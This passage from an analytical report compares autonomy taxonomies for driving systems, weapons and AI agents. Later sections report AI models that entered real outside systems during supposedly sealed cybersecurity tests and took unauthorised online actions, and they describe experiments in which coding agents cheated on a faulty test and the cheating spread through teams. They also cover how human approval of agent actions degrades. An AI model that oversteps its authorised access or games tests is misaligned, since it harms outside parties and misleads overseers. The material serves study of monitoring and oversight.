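| AI developers' thresholds | Drafts begun after internal results came close to the old line | Drafts begun earlier, or a new safeguard that costs about as much as the one it replaced |

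NHTSA could learn a lot by collecting both crash reports and miles driven for each feature. If Level 2 features that turn at intersections crashed much more often than simpler ones on comparable roads, Koopman's line would mark a real difference in danger. Researchers would also want to read what happened in each crash, but Tesla has withheld its crash descriptions from the public as confidential business information.

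If a state extended its testing rules to Level 2+, the change might also serve as a natural experiment. Comparing a company's software before and after the rule would show whether the company had redesigned the system, for example by removing the turning feature or building much stronger driver monitoring. If the company had changed only its paperwork, that would suggest relabelling.

Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must report to Congress each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If those reports also counted exemptions, Congress could compare them with the new waiver notices and rule out some explanations. Twenty exemptions and no reviews would suggest that weapons were going unreviewed because they were exempt, while a run of waivers would suggest that the Pentagon was routinely claiming urgent need. The incident repository in the Senate committee's draft,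 which Liang describes, could then show whether exempt weapons malfunction more often than reviewed ones.

Deterrence would be harder to find, because none of these reports would include a weapon that nobody proposed. The files of the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons may contain some evidence. Since 2023 the group has answered officials' questions about whether a planned system would need review, and the useful records would be the questions that never led to a proposal.

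## Whether the assigned level matches what systems do in use

A company can honestly assign its product a level that misrepresents how people use it. The level describes how the designers meant to divide the work between person and machine, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on how person and machine actually divide it during use.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

At Level 2 the driver's main job is to watch a machine drive. *Unsafe At Any Level*, by researchers who study automation in aviation and the armed forces, points out that engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up this kind of monitoring for long. The article calls Level 2 a case of "leftover allocation", in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person, without asking whether the remaining tasks add up to a job that someone can do. Thomas Sheridan, who devised the ten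 undersea levels with Verplank, has also cited the car levels as an example of a scale that doesn't suit its context.

Supervision also tends to get worse as the automation gets better. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman imagines a car that stops at only half of stop signs, so its driver will keep a foot near the brake. If the car has instead stopped at 999 signs in a row, hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth.

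In an invented example, a Level 2 car misses one stop sign in 10 and its wary driver catches 99% of the misses, so together they run one sign in 1,000. A later version, also Level 2, misses only one in 1,000, but its relaxed driver catches just 5% of the misses, so together they run one in about 1,050. The software has become 100 times better at spotting stop signs, but the road is hardly any safer.

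A controlled study of how programmers supervise an agent found a decline of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

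The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and those who saw more than 50 requests may have differed from those who saw few. But even if real users were five times as vigilant as the testers, they would still let through almost a third of the dangerous commands. The percentages don't apply to drivers, who have their own lives at stake, so evidence about drivers has to come from crashes.

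### Drivers who passed the attention check

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after cars using it hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Autopilot combines steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and Tesla described it as Level 2. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on at the time or shortly before. The investigators set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash, or they could not tell what had happened.

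In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. That time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds.

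The investigators had data on the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver never braked or braked less than a second before impact. In July 2023, for example, a Tesla at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

These drivers had met Tesla's own requirements for showing that they were paying attention, so the system kept running. The system was labelled Level 2 and the manual contained a warning, but the drivers were not watching the road in the way that Level 2 assumes.

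NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems. All were Level 2, but NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on drivers with software that would operate so freely. When a driver nudged the wheel, Autopilot's steering switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Tesla's design could discourage people from helping with the driving and could also confuse them. In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have cancelled the steering by accident while the car kept controlling its speed.

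The investigation can't show how often Autopilot drivers look away, because its records cover only crashes and leave out drivers who looked up in time. It also doesn't give a crash rate, because Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off air bags or similar devices, and air bags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA therefore based its finding on the circumstances of the crashes, which show that many were avoidable but not that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall.

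In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, about two million of them, and accepted that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. By January 2026 nearly 99% of the cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But the defect lay partly in how drivers behaved, which that figure doesn't measure.

NHTSA soon doubted the remedy and opened a second investigation in April 2024, citing crashes after the fix and its own preliminary tests of repaired cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

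In March 2026, NHTSA moved its separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving to an "engineering analysis", the stage that typically comes before a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson found further deaths in federal records that listed Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

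### Fewer injuries with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's data are evidence that risk does not necessarily rise with the level. Its Level 4 cars have no driver to correct their mistakes, but Waymo reports that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026.

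The calculation starts with the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Since 0.67 / 3.77 is about 0.18, Waymo's rate is 82% lower. Over 271.3 million miles, that comes to about 182 crashes, compared with about 1,023 at the estimated human rate. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

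Most of the work goes into estimating the human crash rate. Waymo's researchers use police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision with a Waymo usually adds only one to Waymo's.

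They also allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. Waymo publishes the data so that others can check it. The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers, including Kusano and Scanlon.

The advantage varies with the type of crash.

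| Injury crashes over the same distance | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo compares itself with everyone who drives in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. The comparison therefore tests whether replacing the present mix of drivers would prevent injuries, but it is less useful for judging how Waymo compares with the careful and competent driver in the British and United Nations rules. The cities have almost no snow, and the mileage data can't be adjusted for time of day, even though human crash rates are higher late at night.

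The comparison does not cover freeways. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets.

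A Level 4 system has to handle the fallback itself, so no person in the car is responsible for noticing when a road closure creates conditions the system was not designed for. But the level does not show how reliably the system recognises cones, a missing lane or a police officer's improvised roadblock. The injury figures would not have shown the problem either, since nobody was hurt.

CBT News reported in November 2026 that NHTSA was examining whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from breaking the rules around school buses. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA had asked Tesla much the same question two years earlier, although Tesla's cars relied on drivers and Waymo's had none.

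Comparing Waymo's crashes with Autopilot's can't establish that Level 4 is safer than Level 2. Waymo's figures cover known miles on particular streets, while the Autopilot file is a collection of crashes without a matching mileage. Drivers also choose when to switch a Level 2 feature on, and may choose the easy stretches. Most importantly, a Level 2 crash record reflects the driver and the software together, because an alert driver corrects software mistakes that an inattentive one would miss. Waymo's record does show that removing the human driver need not raise the number of injuries, at least on the streets where the company has chosen to work.

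### Agents whose users change the settings

Someone using an AI agent can often change how much it does alone by changing a single setting, whereas a driver cannot turn a Level 2 car into a Level 4 one. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. An inspector who went by that default would have recorded a closely supervised agent, even if the user had changed the setting.

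Many users gave the agent more autonomy than its assigned level implied. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. A later article from the company reported that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses all permission requests. Nearly half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had also written standing permissions for certain commands, and most of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

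Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

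Most of the agent's turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people were giving the agent longer jobs as well as getting better software. A certificate based on a model and its tools would have missed the part of the change that came from how people used the agent.

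The same research covered nearly a million tool calls, single actions such as running code or sending a message, by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, but this figure is probably too high because the AI model used to classify them sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they didn't. Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

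The most independent actions often carried little risk. On scales from 1 to 10, routine checks that a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are an AI model's rough judgments about one company's customers, and nearly half of the activity was programming. The scores fit the pattern at Dayos, which gives its agent the most freedom over password resets.

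In August 2026 Anthropic began making its automated checker the default for many Claude Code users, so the agent now asks them for approval far less often. On a scale of user involvement this counts as more autonomy, but it may have reduced harm. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the checker. Users had chosen their own mode and the two groups may have differed in other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. It does suggest that, as with Waymo, a machine can sometimes do better without a person who supervised it mostly in name.

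### Tests that were not sealed off

Feng and colleagues are more willing to accept their highest level of autonomy in a closed environment, where an agent's mistakes cannot affect anyone outside. That judgment depends on whether the environment really is closed. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its models had entered the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

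Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither the company nor its testing partner had known about the connection. The setting was mislabeled. No grade for the model's skill or independence would have revealed the error, and an inspector who relied on the test's description would have repeated it.

The wrong label explains only part of what happened. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September it reported a fourth incident and withdrew much of that explanation. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but when researchers reran the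 episode from earlier points, it usually carried on.

Accurate information about the setting is not enough to prevent such behaviour, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British government test in which the testers deliberately gave a model internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions online. But people who know that a test is connected to the internet can at least watch it more closely. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

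### When naming the responsible party is enough

A defender of autonomy levels could reply that a taxonomy only needs to state who is responsible for what, and that other rules can check how well they do it. Koopman criticizes the SAE levels but accepts part of this argument. His *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) leaves the levels as they are and sets out what else Levels 2 and 3 would need to be safe.

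For Level 2 he would add effective driver monitoring, which J3016 treats as optional. Level 3 is harder because the person has even less to do. One solution is monitoring that keeps people ready to take over even though they have no part in the driving. Another is a car that detects every fault that matters, stops in its lane whenever it can't reach a safer place, and is used only on roads where stopping in a lane is acceptably safe.

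The reply works well for Waymo. Level 4 establishes that the passenger is not driving, and crash reports and mileage then let outsiders judge the company's performance. California could close the freeways to Waymo's cars, and NHTSA could question the company's school-bus fix, without disputing the level. Waymo also has the engineers and data to correct problems, so holding it responsible makes sense.

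NHTSA's recall of Autopilot also partly supports the reply. The agency found a defect in a Level 2 system without having to show that it wasn't Level 2. But the crashes in its detailed analysis go back to early 2018, and the recall came only at the end of 2023. In the meantime, drivers were responsible for preventing these crashes and were badly placed to do it. *Unsafe At Any Level* compares them to someone in a two-person team whose partner alone has the instructions, who may have to finish the work without notice, and who will get all the blame if it fails. Making drivers in that position responsible does little to prevent crashes, though it may settle who pays for them.

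The level can also affect whether the other rules apply, as the Level 2 loophole shows. A performance check can complement the label only if the check still applies when the label changes. A useful start would be to ask, as Koopman does of any Level 2 crash blamed on inattention, whether the car detected that the driver wasn't paying attention and whether it then did anything to reduce the danger.

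That reply mostly doesn't hold yet for AI agents, because nobody does the job for them that NHTSA does for cars. The figures on how people supervise Claude Code exist because its maker, Anthropic, chose to collect and publish them. Anthropic concludes from them that governments should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, because the agents it sells are more useful when they stop less often. But a reviewer who catches only one dangerous command in 20 is a strong argument for the conclusion.

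"In a position to intervene" is about as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a company could claim it for almost any product. The experiment with the testers suggests that a regulator could make it more definite by having companies slip harmless imitations of dangerous actions into ordinary work and report how many their users stop. Some of the results might be good. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole job.

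## Whether one taxonomy can serve both purposes

Autonomy levels don't show how often people stop a dangerous command, so an official who needs that information has to measure it separately. It would be simpler if engineers could use a single label to see how a system works and officials could use the same label to see which duties apply to it.

Suppose an official has to grade five systems under four schemes. The first two are Hashimi's Tesla and a Waymo robotaxi. The third is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then destroys itself by hitting it. Its operator chooses every target. The last two are the same coding agent with different settings. In one setting it proposes each action and waits for approval, and in the other it runs overnight with approval switched off, and its user can only shut it down. The agent's developer has judged the underlying model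 to be below the threshold for automated research.

| System | SAE level | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | User-role level | Automated-research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised city-driving car | 2 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Robotaxi | 4 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Loitering munition | Does not apply | Semi-autonomous | Does not apply | Does not apply |
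| Coding agent that asks before each action | Does not apply | Does not apply | 1 | Below |
| Same agent, approval switched off | Does not apply | Does not apply | 5 | Below |

Thirteen of the twenty grades are "does not apply". The official could replace some of them by applying a scheme more broadly. Liu and colleagues, for example, apply the user-role levels to physical agents, including Waymo's cars, and put the riskiest at Level 5. A robotaxi would then have the same label as a program that tidies code overnight, although only the robotaxi can run someone over.

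Grading the coding agent also took some judgment. Feng and colleagues say that a Level 1 agent carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them, which fits the agent that asks first. But they also expect a Level 1 user to plan the work, and many coding agents write their own plans. The overnight agent would be closer to Level 3 than Level 5 if its user could still pause it and send it corrections.

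The two coding agents have the same capability result, even though only one of them has a user who could stop a mistaken deletion. The user-role levels reflect that difference by putting them at opposite ends of the scale, but a thief who copied the model would get the same skills from either agent.

A munition's class can also change while its hardware stays the same. Just Security gives the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone whose manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded the drone had operated fully autonomously there, which STM disputes.

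### A combined taxonomy always exists

None of these schemes' makers has offered the following argument. A taxonomy is a partition, meaning that it puts every system into exactly one class, which can be "does not apply" for systems outside its scope. A legal duty also divides systems into those it should cover and those it should not. The taxonomy serves the duty only if the duty should cover either all or none of the systems in each class.

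Suppose a class contains 100 systems, 30 of which need a safety review. Wherever officials set the threshold for review, the whole class falls on one side of it, so they either carry out 70 unnecessary reviews or let the 30 systems that need one go into use unreviewed.

Few laws meet this condition exactly. A speed limit applies to skilled and clumsy drivers alike, and hardly anyone wants a separate limit for each driver. In practice, a class is good enough if the mistakes within it aren't serious enough to justify the work of sorting the systems further.

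It is always possible to build a taxonomy that serves two purposes. If engineers and lawyers need different classes, its maker can group two systems together only when they share both an engineering class and a legal class. Six engineering levels and three legal classes give at most 18 combined classes.

British law, for example, can be simplified to three classes of feature: unauthorised, authorised for use with a user-in-charge, and authorised for use without one. Levels 0 to 2 fit only the unauthorised class, which gives three combinations. Level 3 adds two, because it normally needs a person ready to take over and so does not fit the class without a user-in-charge. Levels 4 and 5 can each fall into any of the three classes, which adds six. The combined taxonomy would have 11 classes in use, and engineers and lawyers could read both a car's level and its legal status from its class.

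One taxonomy can therefore serve both purposes, but it may not be possible to rank its classes in a single order. A Level 4 car without authorisation is neither above nor below a Level 3 car that has it. Anyone who ranked all 11 classes would have to decide whether the engineer's order or the lawyer's mattered more.

### Size, measurement and incentives

Each new yes-or-no duty can double the number of classes, so ten more could turn the 11 classes into as many as 11,264. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of how people build and use categories, describes a similar problem with death certificates. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed about 34 million combinations. A complete guide to filling in the certificate would have taken 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Doctors relied on favourite categories instead, and autopsy findings,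 when there were any, often differed from the certificate.

A combined label is harder to measure because its two parts become available at different times. A carmaker chooses a feature's level early, so its engineers know what to build. Officials need evidence of how the finished car drives, which may not exist for years. The combined label would therefore be incomplete when the engineers needed it most.

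The argument from set theory also depends on systems staying the same when a duty applies to their class, but makers may redesign or relabel them. Bowker and Star describe how officials once quarantined ships returning from Mecca for long enough that any infected passengers would show symptoms. The delay was expensive, and a black market in clean bills of health soon appeared. If a carmaker similarly understates a feature's level to escape a duty, its customers and suppliers also get a less accurate description. Separate labels would confine most of the inaccuracy to the legal label.

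### Whether purpose causes the blind spots

A scale made for governance can have the same gap as one made for engineers, so a taxonomy's purpose does not always explain what it omits. An engineering scale may leave out hazards because designers handle them separately. But Interface wrote its five agent levels to help decide who pays for damage, and they do not record whether anyone can undo that damage.

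A rival explanation is that the makers of agent scales copied the form of older ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel started from the SAE driving levels and replaced the driver with a principal. Liu and colleagues trace the levels they use back through the SAE scale to the ten undersea levels. Agent scales may have inherited the driving scale's single axis and its method of classifying one system at a time, along with its numbering.

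Schemes with the same form but different purposes let us compare the two explanations. Lassiter and Bent describe agents on five dimensions so that researchers can evaluate and compare them: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time). None of the five measures how much harm a mistake would do. ARC, the risk-tiering scheme by Liu and colleagues, also has several axes, but it was made for people who manage risk, and its axes include reversibility and the number of people a failure would reach. Because the two schemes have a similar form, their different purposes probably explain why only ARC covers the extent of harm.

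A taxonomy's form also affects which risks it shows. ARC and Interface's levels are both for governance, but only ARC scores reversibility separately, because it does not have to fit everything into one number. However, this comparison covers only three schemes, and people may choose several axes because they care about harm, in which case purpose would explain the form as well.

The habit of classifying one system at a time comes only partly from the driving scale. The Pentagon's directive also classifies individual weapon systems, and its first version came out in 2012, two years before the SAE levels. A likelier reason is that armed forces buy weapons one programme at a time and somebody has to sign for each. Some engineers did consider groups, such as the ALFUS group, which counted cooperating vehicles as part of a mission's complexity. SAE also has a companion scale for vehicles that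 work together.

Feng and colleagues also point out that a team of only Level 1 agents would wait for orders, while a team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. But their certificates grade each agent separately, which works only if the danger of a group depends on the properties of its members.

### Cheating that spreads through a group

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how agents behave when they can see each other's work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the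 faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, where each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

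In another experiment, rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better before a cheat was marked as accepted. When the record did not mark a planted cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat was marked as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

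Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

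These numbers are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and the networks ran on a single model. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. The choice of model also mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

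Even so, the experiments show a risk that a label for a single agent can't record. Two copies of gpt-5.6-luna could have the same tools and instructions and differ only in what their teammates have done. One has honest teammates, while the other has a teammate whose cheat has been accepted. Both copies would have the same user-role level and the same capability result. They would also get the same score on an added axis for whether an agent reads other agents' work.

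ARC gives a group the tier of its highest-rated member. This rule accounts for a dangerous agent among harmless ones, but not for danger that arises only when agents are connected. Vaid's agents worked without a person, so ARC would put them in its top tier anyway. But it would rate a network of 256 medium-risk agents as medium risk, even if connecting them made them dangerous. Liu and colleagues plan to extend ARC's coverage of multi-agent systems.

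### One ladder with duties attached

The best argument for a single ladder is that people can remember it. A buyer, an inspector and a judge can all use the same number, and a small company does not have to fill in a long questionnaire. A ladder works well when a duty depends on the same fact as the level. For example, Level 2 requires the driver to watch the road, so a rule that the car must check whether the driver is watching fits that level.

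A single taxonomy causes problems when a duty depends on something it doesn't classify. Koopman's Level 2+ would help regulators, and Wendling's firm line between Levels 2 and 3 helps drivers, but a single scale can't include both. Adding Level 2+ would also force everyone who uses the scale in a contract or statute to decide whether "Level 2" now includes it.

### A profile on several axes

A profile avoids that fight by recording several facts separately. ARC scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve axes.

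| Axis | Score 1 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole organisation |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out full transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Other domains or outside systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small area | The whole organisation or the public |
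| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless data | Regulated or most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences |
| Data egress paths | Tightly limited outputs | Several tools or outside routes |

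A single score of 3, or user-role Level 5, puts an agent in the high-risk tier. An agent whose highest score is 2 is medium risk, and only an agent that scores 1 on everything can be low risk.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a system that helps people make medical or financial decisions. It goes into the high tier because it scores 3 for data sensitivity, even though the average of its 12 scores is fairly low, at 1.42. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

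ARC also uses the average to separate low from medium risk, but under its stated rules the average never changes the result. The average can reach 1.5 only if some score is above 1, and a single score above 1 already rules out the low tier.

Twelve axes with three scores each allow 3¹² = 531,441 profiles. Only one is low risk and 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 are medium, so more than 99% are high risk before the user-role level is considered. Real agents are not spread evenly over these profiles, but of the seven example types that Liu and colleagues rate, four are high risk, three are medium and none are low. A tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is medium risk.

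One of the seven examples is also hard to reconcile with the table of axes. Liu and colleagues describe commerce agents as making purchases and payments, but give them 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. A score of 3 would move these agents from medium to high risk. If the scheme's creators can score an example this way, busy compliance staff probably will too, and Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring as a main limitation. If two assessors agreed on each axis 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would give the same scores on all twelve axes only 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

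The case for a profile is still strong inside an organisation with many duties to meet. Staff can assess an agent once, and a privacy officer can then look at its data scores while an engineer looks at reversibility. When a new duty arrives, the organisation may already have the facts it needs.

Much of this benefit disappears when ARC reduces the profile to three tiers. A decision tool that handles sensitive data and a surgical robot that can do irreversible harm both fall in the high tier and start from the same list of controls. A checklist of extra factors, such as financial transactions, helps adjust the recommended controls. An organisation could go further and link each control to the axis that makes it necessary, such as backups for irreversible actions and restricted access for sensitive data.

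### Shared words and separate tests

The remaining design keeps a common vocabulary but gives each duty its own test. Lawmakers could then adopt the legal test Koopman wants for cars that turn at intersections, and SAE would not have to change its levels. If experience showed that motorway ramps mattered less than Koopman thought, lawmakers could change the test without changing any engineering documents.

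Bowker and Star use the term "boundary objects" for things that several groups share and that meet the information needs of each. Groups define these objects loosely when they share them and more tightly for their own work. In one museum, amateur bird-watchers and professional biologists attached very different meanings to the same dead birds but could still cooperate over them. "Level 3" can be shared in a similar way. Across the car industry it means roughly that the car drives while a person stands ready, and British law can specify for its own purposes what that person must do.

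Keeping a separate record can also make a description more honest. Bowker and Star note that in some countries a death certificate has two parts, a public one for the funeral director and an anonymous one for the health statistics. Doctors who had to show the cause of death to the family sometimes recorded syphilis as heart failure or suicide as a stroke. They have less reason to disguise the cause on the anonymous part. Similarly, engineers could describe an agent more frankly in a design record that did not by itself decide which duties applied, though investigators might still ask to see it.

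Besides the extra paperwork, another problem is that people can use one word in different senses without noticing. Bowker and Star imagine two clerks entering records into the same medical database. One regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out, while the other regards it as a routine procedure and includes it. Someone who later compiles statistics may never learn that the entries are not comparable. Crash statistics could go wrong in the same way if one company reported its supervised prototypes as Level 2 and another reported its own as Level 4.

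It may also be too early to choose shared terms for AI agents. Bowker and Star say that boundary objects grow out of lasting cooperation, and SAE's committee has had more than a decade to develop its levels with the car industry. The agent scales are only a few years old and still differ in what they measure, so a regulator who imposed one now might have to replace it soon. Bowker and Star also say that the idea works best for groups of roughly equal standing, but the people most at risk from weapons have no part in writing the definitions.

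Separate tests have one clear advantage for groups of agents, because they can apply to something other than an agent. Vaid suggests that a system should mark work as accepted only after the work passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings should reach the team before the work is accepted. A regulator could require whoever runs the shared record to do both, without changing any agent's autonomy level.
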